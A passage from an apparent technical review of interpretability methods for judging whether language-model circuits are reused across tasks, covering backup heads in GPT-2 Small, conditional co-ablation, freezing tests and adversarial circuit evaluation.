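| Heads shared with the original circuit | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Edges shared with the original circuit | 110 of 120 (92%) | 110 of 130 (85%) |
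| Logit difference, full model | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Logit difference, original circuit | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Logit difference, extended circuit | 1.62 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that circuits are more flexible and general than researchers had thought. Li and colleagues also cite the study as a demonstration of reuse across prompt variants. There is a good case for this reading. The path patching ran on the full model, so S2 Hacking can't have produced its results. We would also expect the reversed effect from the second "Mary" if the heads still signal repetition as before. On this view, the heads generalize, and the three-step algorithm described them too simply. Inhibition from two repeated names can compete, and the model can still predict "Mary" when it isn't the only name left.

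The overlap of 26 out of 26 heads is incomplete evidence of reuse. Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and added to it, so only finding new heads could have lowered the overlap. The original heads would have counted as reused even if some no longer mattered. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, and Nainani and colleagues describe no new knockout of the name movers to test whether these heads still act as backups.

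The extended circuits also leave part of the behavior unexplained. On TripleIO, the extra edges reduce the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25. On DoubleIO, the gap shrinks only from 0.60 to 0.50, because the circuit goes from outperforming the model to underperforming it.

Another difficulty is that both the full model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the correct name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 is responsible, because it attends much more to whichever name comes first. But by their own account of these heads, more attention to the first "Mary" should make its repetition easier to detect. The inhibition heads should then suppress "Mary" more, and performance should get worse. They leave a closer study of how the model chooses between the names to future work.

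### Why sufficiency is weak evidence of reuse

A sufficiency test can remove a misleading signal, as on DoubleIO. It can also remove another route that the intact model prefers, a possibility that the tests on rare and common words left open. Suppose a researcher finds route A on one task and then tests it on a second task, where route B can also produce the answer and each route takes over fully if the other fails:

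| Second task | A does the work, B is a backup | B does the work, A is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate A | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Remove A | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Remove B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A's direct contribution in the intact model | Large | Small |

The model reuses A only in the first case, but all three ablation experiments give the same results in both.

A faithfulness score close to 100% doesn't solve the problem, because the effects of components outside the circuit can cancel out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the gap between model and circuit is the effect of noising all of those components at once, which combines their separate effects and every interaction among them. If some outside components raise the logit difference by 1 and others lower it by 1, the circuit can match the model's score perfectly even though it omits both groups.

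Something similar happens when researchers average over different kinds of prompt. The original circuit scores too low on the original prompts and too high on DoubleIO. If a researcher mixed the two kinds in equal numbers, the average logit difference would be 2.80 for the model and 2.92 for the circuit. The circuit would seem 104% faithful, which is closer to 100% than its score on either kind of prompt alone.

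Transfer scores also depend on how easy the new prompts are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for several versions of the indirect object task. One, found on prompts with added filler, had a faithfulness of 0.18 on those prompts and 0.33 on plain two-person prompts. Both scores are poor, and the higher one doesn't mean the model relies on this circuit more when there is no filler.

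### Failures hidden by a good average

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for ordinary prompts on which the indirect object circuit behaves least like the model. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between model and circuit for each of the million pairs. In a second test, they used only pairs that had the same place and object, as in the original dataset.

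| Pairs | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Any combination | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%. At 2.49 the probability would be 8%, and at 8.83 it would be less than 0.02%.

The prompts with the largest divergences look ordinary. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven", with a logit more than 5 above that of its second-ranked prediction. In all ten worst cases listed for matched pairs, the circuit repeats the subject's name.

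Eight of these ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although the dataset contains five less romantic objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. They support the pattern by comparing objects and places across the whole sample, but they do not identify any such component. All ten prompts use the same template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun", so the wording could matter as much as the object.

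When they allowed any combination of prompts, the circuit's top answer was "them" in eight of the ten worst cases. This happened because, in the corrupted prompts, two people go somewhere and a third person gives something away, which makes "them" a natural ending. Components outside the circuit therefore probably help determine whether the answer should be a name or a pronoun. The usual logit difference compares only the two names, so it would miss this contribution.

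These are the worst of a million cases, and the circuit does much better on most matched pairs. Some circuits also do well in the same test. For the greater-than task, the maximum divergence on matched pairs was only 0.60, and the top answers were still valid in the ten worst cases. But for a claim of reuse, rare failures can matter more than their effect on the average suggests. If the model relies on components outside the circuit for a kind of prompt that is rare in one task and common in another, a circuit that looks faithful on the first task may explain little of the model's behavior on the second.

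Small samples are unlikely to reveal such failures reliably. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes about 1,050 independent prompts to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of half a percentage point. Nainani and colleagues used 200 prompts per variant, which is enough to estimate an average but not to describe the worst 1% of prompts.

A circuit can also be tested on prompts the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 indirect object prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of the 60,000 prompts but reproduce none of its errors. The study therefore searches for further head outputs that would help the circuit reproduce those errors too.

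### Tracing signals in the intact model

To support a claim of reuse on DoubleIO, researchers would need to show that the circuit's signals determine the answer in the intact model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method that could help. It starts from heads that directly affect the answer and asks why each one attends where it does:

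1. It splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution into the directions that can affect the head's attention.
2. It removes the most influential pieces from the attention calculation, one after another, until the head's attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold.
3. It treats the removed pieces as the signals behind that attention, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

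The method takes all activations from one ordinary run of the model and changes only the attention calculation, so later components cannot compensate. If either of two signals alone is enough to maintain the head's attention, the method has to remove both and therefore finds both. But if the attention depends on both, removing one is enough to disrupt it, and the method may miss the other.

Franco and colleagues found that the circuits traced for individual prompts form distinct groups. In GPT-2 Small, the groups depend strongly on the order of the names. The researchers also gave models the indirect object task in several languages. The circuits for different languages shared components, but the signals were often specific to a language. Circuits that share heads can therefore differ in the information those heads use, and a list of the shared heads would not show this.

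On each DoubleIO prompt, a researcher could separately measure how strongly the inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" and away from "Mary". They could also record the name movers' attention and direct contribution to the logit difference, without ablating anything. If the model reuses the original mechanism, the balance between the two steering signals should predict its answer on individual prompts for both orders of the names, including the roughly 11% of prompts on which it prefers "John". If the model often answers "Mary" when the signals favor "John", it probably has another route to the answer on those prompts.

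## Experiments that separate reuse from substitution

To find out whether two tasks share a head, a researcher has to search for backup heads on each task and then check whether the intact model uses them. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation does the search, and on GPT-2 Small it finds backups that ordinary single-head rankings miss. But two tasks can share a backup that the intact model uses for neither, so a better search can also lead researchers to overclaim reuse.

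### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation starts from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows. The researcher ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing all the primary heads together. The score is the growth in the head's effect:

score = E(effect without the primary heads) − E(effect in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change in the logits across the whole vocabulary:

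E(v) = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and a change that moves all the logits equally counts for nothing.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 in the intact model and by 1.5 without the primary heads. E is 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so the score is 0.32. An irrelevant head scores about zero, but so does an important head whose effect is the same in both states.

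E also doesn't measure the direction of a head's effect. If ablating the head had raised "Mary" by 1.5 after the removal, E would still be 0.36, although the head would then be working against the right answer. A head can also switch from harmful to helpful while its effect gets smaller, as head 11.2 does when measured by the logit difference, and E could rank such a head low.

### Recovering the known backups

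In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
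| Ablation effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Measuring effects only after the removal works less well than subtracting the effects measured before it, because some heads have large effects in both states and the subtraction removes these heads. Even so, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty are known backups. Some of the others may also be backups, since the published list is probably incomplete.

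The comparison with 0.665 understates how informative the intact model is. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the indirect object gives 0.96. Neither ranking requires an ablation, though both use knowledge about the name movers. Both AUCs are also higher because all eight known backups are in layers 9 to 11. Within those layers, they fall to 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation.

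Wang and colleagues found the eight backups with a knockout, so one would expect another knockout to find them too. The five backups that Gong and colleagues identified without removing any name movers are a fairer test. Conditional co-ablation recovers them with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

They also ran the kind of control the Hydra study lacked, to check whether heads respond to any large disturbance. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the known backups ranked slightly lower than other heads. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes, not just on how much damage the removal does.

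A short list of primary heads is safer than a long one that includes doubtful cases. Removing only one or two of the three name movers worked as well as removing all three, but adding unrelated heads to the three lowered the AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

### Freezing the heads that respond

A high score shows that a head matters more after the removal, but not that a change in the head repaired the damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact run:

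repair by a set of heads = Y(primary heads ablated) − Y(primary heads ablated, set frozen)

where Y is the logit difference. If the heads' response was holding up the answer, freezing them lowers Y.

| Eight heads frozen | Known backups among them | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top heads by conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top heads by the best gradient-based score | 0 | 1.36 |
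| Heads whose output varies with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 |
| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation carry part of the repair. But a larger loss from freezing a set of heads does not make that set a better list of backups, because freezing a set with no known backups caused more than twice the loss of freezing the known backups. Gong and colleagues therefore use freezing to check that a set matters after the removal, not to identify the backups.

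One likely reason for the large losses is that freezing also preserves suppression of the correct answer. For example, freezing head 10.7 would keep its suppression of "Mary" at full strength and lower the logit difference, even though 10.7 is not a backup head that copies names. So freezing does not distinguish a head that takes over another head's function from one that reduces its suppression of the correct answer.

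Freezing also detects only heads whose output changes. Removing the name movers cannot change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, so freezing either one has no effect, whatever it contributes to the answer.

In two further tests, Gong and colleagues compared the eight selected heads with the known backups as a group, knocking out the name movers along with one set or the other. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. They call this a close match, but the gap was 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones, and the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57. The full probability distributions agreed better, with a divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random heads.

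They also tested whether adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit makes it react to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. Adding them shrank the gap between circuit and model from 0.47 to 0.24. But adding eight heads chosen only by their effect after the removal shrank it to 0.18, although only one of the eight was a known backup. A circuit can evidently react like the model without containing the heads responsible for the model's reaction.

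### Other mechanisms and models

Backups are known only for the indirect object circuit, so Gong and colleagues used freezing as the standard elsewhere. They removed one type of head at a time (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads), using three kinds of prompt for each type, and correlated each remaining head's score with the repair measured by freezing that head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. The average was 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads.

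The score therefore only weakly predicts how much a given head repairs, even for the name movers, where the AUC is 0.941. A high AUC is compatible with a weak correlation because the AUC measures only whether eight particular heads rank high, while the correlation depends on the order of all the candidates. Most candidates probably repair very little, which would make their order largely noise. The score also does not distinguish effects that help the answer from those that harm it, whereas the repair measured by freezing can be positive or negative.

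On eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by the conditional co-ablation score. The damage exceeded that from removing ten random heads in every model, and averaged 6.7 times as much across model families. However, the gradient-based score that reached only 0.665 on GPT-2 Small averaged 6.9 times as much, and it does not require removing the primary heads first. The large advantage of conditional co-ablation may therefore be specific to backups like those in the indirect object circuit.

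### Searching again after removing a circuit

Another check is to remove an entire circuit and look for a second one. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for animacy, the distinction between living or acting things and inanimate ones. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by an animate word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by an inanimate one like "storm". In four models, they used a gradient-based search to find the smallest circuit they could that reached 85% faithfulness. They then removed all of its connections and searched the rest of the model for another circuit. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

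| Model | Best new circuit, whole circuit removed | Best new circuit, top 20 removed | Everything that remains, top 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The figures are faithfulness scores, where 1 matches the full model's preference on the clean prompt ("inspected") and 0 matches its preference on the corrupted one ("flooded"). Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong, compact backup circuit. They add that redundancy could still be spread over more connections, or show up with a different measure or dataset.

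The last column suggests that the second search added little, because the ablation had already shown that nothing compensates for losing the top 20 connections. Without them, the whole remaining model answers the clean prompt almost as if it were the corrupted one, so a circuit made from part of that model is unlikely to do much better.

The rest of the mechanism may still have substitutes. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Removing a bottleneck like this would cut off the input to every later route, including any backups. Similarly, backup name movers in GPT-2 Small would look useless if a researcher also removed the heads that supply their information about which name to avoid.

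The original circuit, which has 1,342 connections in GPT-2 Small and 16,806 in Llama, may also already contain the substitutes. If it contains both a primary head and its backup, removing the circuit removes both, and the second search cannot find either. Conditional co-ablation avoids this by removing only the heads that share one role and leaving their inputs in place.

Punzo and colleagues also removed other groups of 20 connections, chosen from those ranked 21 to 200. Faithfulness stayed at or above 0.58 whichever group they removed, so removing 20 highly ranked connections does not always destroy the behavior. But the milder damage could mean either that these other connections matter less or that they have substitutes.

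The lack of a second circuit on one task does not mean that the model uses the first circuit on a related task. On passive sentences from another dataset, with names as the possible answers, the four original circuits were correct only 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

### When two tasks share only a reserve

Suppose that tasks 1 and 2 have different primary heads, and that the same backup head B can replace either. The logit differences are the same on both tasks:

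| State of the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 |
| Without B | 2.0 |
| Without the primary head | 1.8 |
| Without both | 0.2 |

Ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating it after the task's primary head has been ablated lowers performance by 1.6. Joint ablation therefore reveals B on both tasks, and a researcher might add it to both circuits. Each circuit would then have two heads, and the overlap would rise from zero to one of the three distinct heads.

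But neither task relies on B in the intact model, so B is a shared backup rather than a reused component. A search meant to keep the researcher from missing reuse has instead led them to claim reuse where there is none.

These four measurements still don't prove that B is idle. Suppose both heads send signals to a later component whose response has an upper limit:

logit difference = 0.2 + 1.8 × min(1, signal from the primary head + signal from B)

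The primary head sends a signal of 1. If B is a reserve, it sends nothing until the primary head is removed and then sends 0.89. But B could also send 0.89 all the time. That would be shared use, and the intact model would have more signal than it needs.

| | Shared reserve | Shared use |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from B, intact model | 0 | 0.89 |
| Signal from B, primary head removed | 0.89 | 0.89 |
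| Logit difference, intact | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference without B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference without the primary head | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Logit difference without both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logit difference without the primary head, B frozen | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Only the freezing test and B's own signal distinguish the two cases. If B is a reserve, freezing it keeps it silent, and the model no longer answers correctly. If B was already sending its signal, freezing it changes nothing. The tasks in the second column do reuse B, even though removing it from the intact model affects neither task.

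In GPT-2 Small, backup head 10.2 resembles a reserve, while heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 resemble heads in regular use, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that their effects hardly depend on the name movers. If these three also copy names or other words on a second task, they could count as reused. Counting 10.2 as reused would require separate evidence that it is active on that task in the intact model.

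### A procedure for comparing two tasks

No single test separates all these possibilities, but a researcher can combine several so that each covers a weakness of the others.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Fix the role in advance | Stretching a role to fit whatever the head does on the second task |
| Measure in both directions | Missing a head because it has a substitute or needs other clean signals |
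| Search for backups on each task | Treating the tasks as different because only one search included backups |
| Freeze the backups | Counting a shared reserve as reuse |
| Compare roles as well as heads | Counting a head that does different work on each task |
| Repeat the extraction | Mistaking variation between searches for a difference between tasks |
| Include a positive control | Trusting a procedure that could not have detected the difference |

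### Fixing the role and measuring in both directions

Before looking at the second task, the researcher should write down which tokens they expect the head to attend to and its output to favor. It also helps to keep the list of heads fixed, because selecting new heads for each task can hide a failure to transfer. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts with the same letters in different orders and measured how the letter counts changed its preference between two answers. When they selected heads separately for each order, ablating them removed 66% to 92% of the effect. When they took eight heads selected for one order and patched them on another, the recovery score ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means full recovery and a negative score means that patching moved the model further from the target.

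This step needs no extra computation, but it can be too strict. A fixed list of heads misses any unlisted head that does the same job, as in GPT-2 XL. Similarly, defining the role as copying the attended word excludes the mover head that attends to "France" and promotes "Paris". The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about particular heads or about a role that other heads may fill.

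Noising and denoising each head takes two runs per head instead of one. Li and colleagues point out that both are useful because removal may merely disrupt the model, while patching can change the answer even if other components would have preserved it after an ablation. They also report the two directions of patching separately, because a good average can hide a poor result in one of them. The results are comparable between tasks only if the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones in similar ways. Neither direction can detect a fully dormant backup.

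### Searching for backups on each task

The researcher should use the same method and cutoff to search for backups on both tasks. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small, conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs over a set of prompts, not counting the intact run. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took Gong and colleagues about six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

A search that didn't start from known primary heads would take far more computation. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and such a search is impossible for current models.

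Conditional co-ablation needs fewer tests because it tests each candidate against only one chosen set, but it can miss backups that substitute for each other. Suppose two backups can each keep the logit difference at 1.8 after the primary head is ablated. Ablating either one as well leaves the difference at 1.8, so both score zero. The method accounts for all interactions between a candidate and the primary heads but none between two candidates. A second round that also ablates the backups found in the first could find more backups, but it would still miss this pair unless the researcher ablated one of the two by chance or because of other evidence.

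Joint ablation may also put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting activations to zero or to a dataset average can push a component's signal outside its normal range. Gong and colleagues tried replacing activations in GPT-2 Small with zeros, averages, values from other prompts, and random values with matching averages and spread. The choice made little difference to the ranking, and the AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. This means the same heads respond to each kind of ablation, but it doesn't show that they respond on any natural prompt.

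The researcher can check this by finding prompts on which the primary heads happen to contribute little and measuring whether the backup heads contribute more. Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, so a head that is only a backup on most prompts of a task may be in regular use on the rest.

### Freezing backups and comparing roles

After finding the backups, the researcher removes the primary heads on each task and freezes each backup's output at its value in the intact model, which takes one more run per backup. If freezing a backup lowers performance further, the change in that head's output was part of the repair. But the head could have started to help or only stopped opposing the answer, so the researcher also needs to measure its direct contribution in the intact model. A contribution near zero suggests that the head was in reserve, and a negative one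 suggests that it was opposing the answer. If freezing makes no difference but the intact contribution is positive on both tasks, both tasks may use the head.

Freezing also creates an artificial state by combining a head's output from an intact run with the rest of a damaged model. Freezing heads one at a time can miss repair that any of several heads can carry out equally well. Freezing them as a group avoids this but doesn't show which head was responsible.

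A head regularly used on both tasks may still do different work on each. According to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), a shared head can change in which facts it responds to and how its output affects later components. Researchers therefore have to compare what the head attends to, what it writes and what later components do with that output. Ordinary runs are enough to measure the first two, but the third usually requires path patching.

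This comparison also removes some trivial overlap. Li and Subramani found three attention heads in all six of their Llama-3.2-3B circuits. One of these heads sends 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt, which inactive heads often do. Li and Subramani also note that two tasks count as sharing a component whenever both rely on it at all, even if they use different features inside it.

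A component may play the same role in two tasks only because the tasks have the same answer format. The heads that Li and colleagues selected on letter prompts also mattered for questions about written reports, but both tasks asked for "yes" or "no". The heads might weigh evidence on both tasks, or they might just help the model choose between "yes" and "no". Researchers could help separate these roles by testing the heads on a task that requires weighing evidence but has other answers, and on a yes/no task that requires no weighing.

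Requiring two tasks to use identical heads would be too strict a test of reuse. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* argues that what matters is whether the heads selected for one task are functionally isolated from the other task. In that study, searches for different relations repeatedly found a component that worked across relations, though its effect depended on the type of relation.

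### Repetition and positive controls

Extracting circuits repeatedly on each task shows how much variation to expect when the task has not changed. The amount depends heavily on the method. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found by greedy search for the same kind of word overlapped by only 0.39, while the animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues extracted from three samples of prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. High agreement doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because a method that always misses the same backup will produce very consistent results.

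Running three repetitions on each of two tasks multiplies the compute by six. In GPT-2 Small, measuring every head in both directions, running conditional co-ablation and freezing each candidate would require about 4,300 runs over a set of prompts. At the speed Gong and colleagues reported for 48 prompts, these runs would take less than two minutes on one GPU, and the same plan for Llama-3.1-8B would take about an hour and a half. Most of the work is choosing the primary heads and comparing their roles, which these methods do not automate.

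The positive control has to contain the distinction the researcher wants to detect. Gong and colleagues simulated 100 backups that were almost silent until the primary components were removed, along with 100 irrelevant components. Conditional co-ablation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, while scores from the intact state were no better than guessing. As noise increased, the AUC of conditional co-ablation fell from 0.95 to 0.63. The simulation tests the formula but not the rest of the procedure, because the researchers generated the effects directly rather than training a network. Models compiled with Tracr are a poor control for backups because most of them have no interactions between components.

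A better control would be to train two versions of a small transformer on the same two tasks. In the first, the researcher could disable the primary head on a fraction of training examples so that another head learns to replace it on both tasks. In the second, the researcher could train the model to rely on that other head for both tasks from the start. The researcher would need to confirm that each model learned the intended arrangement, since a network may solve the tasks in some other way. The procedure should then identify the other head as a shared backup in the first model and as a component that both tasks normally use in the second.
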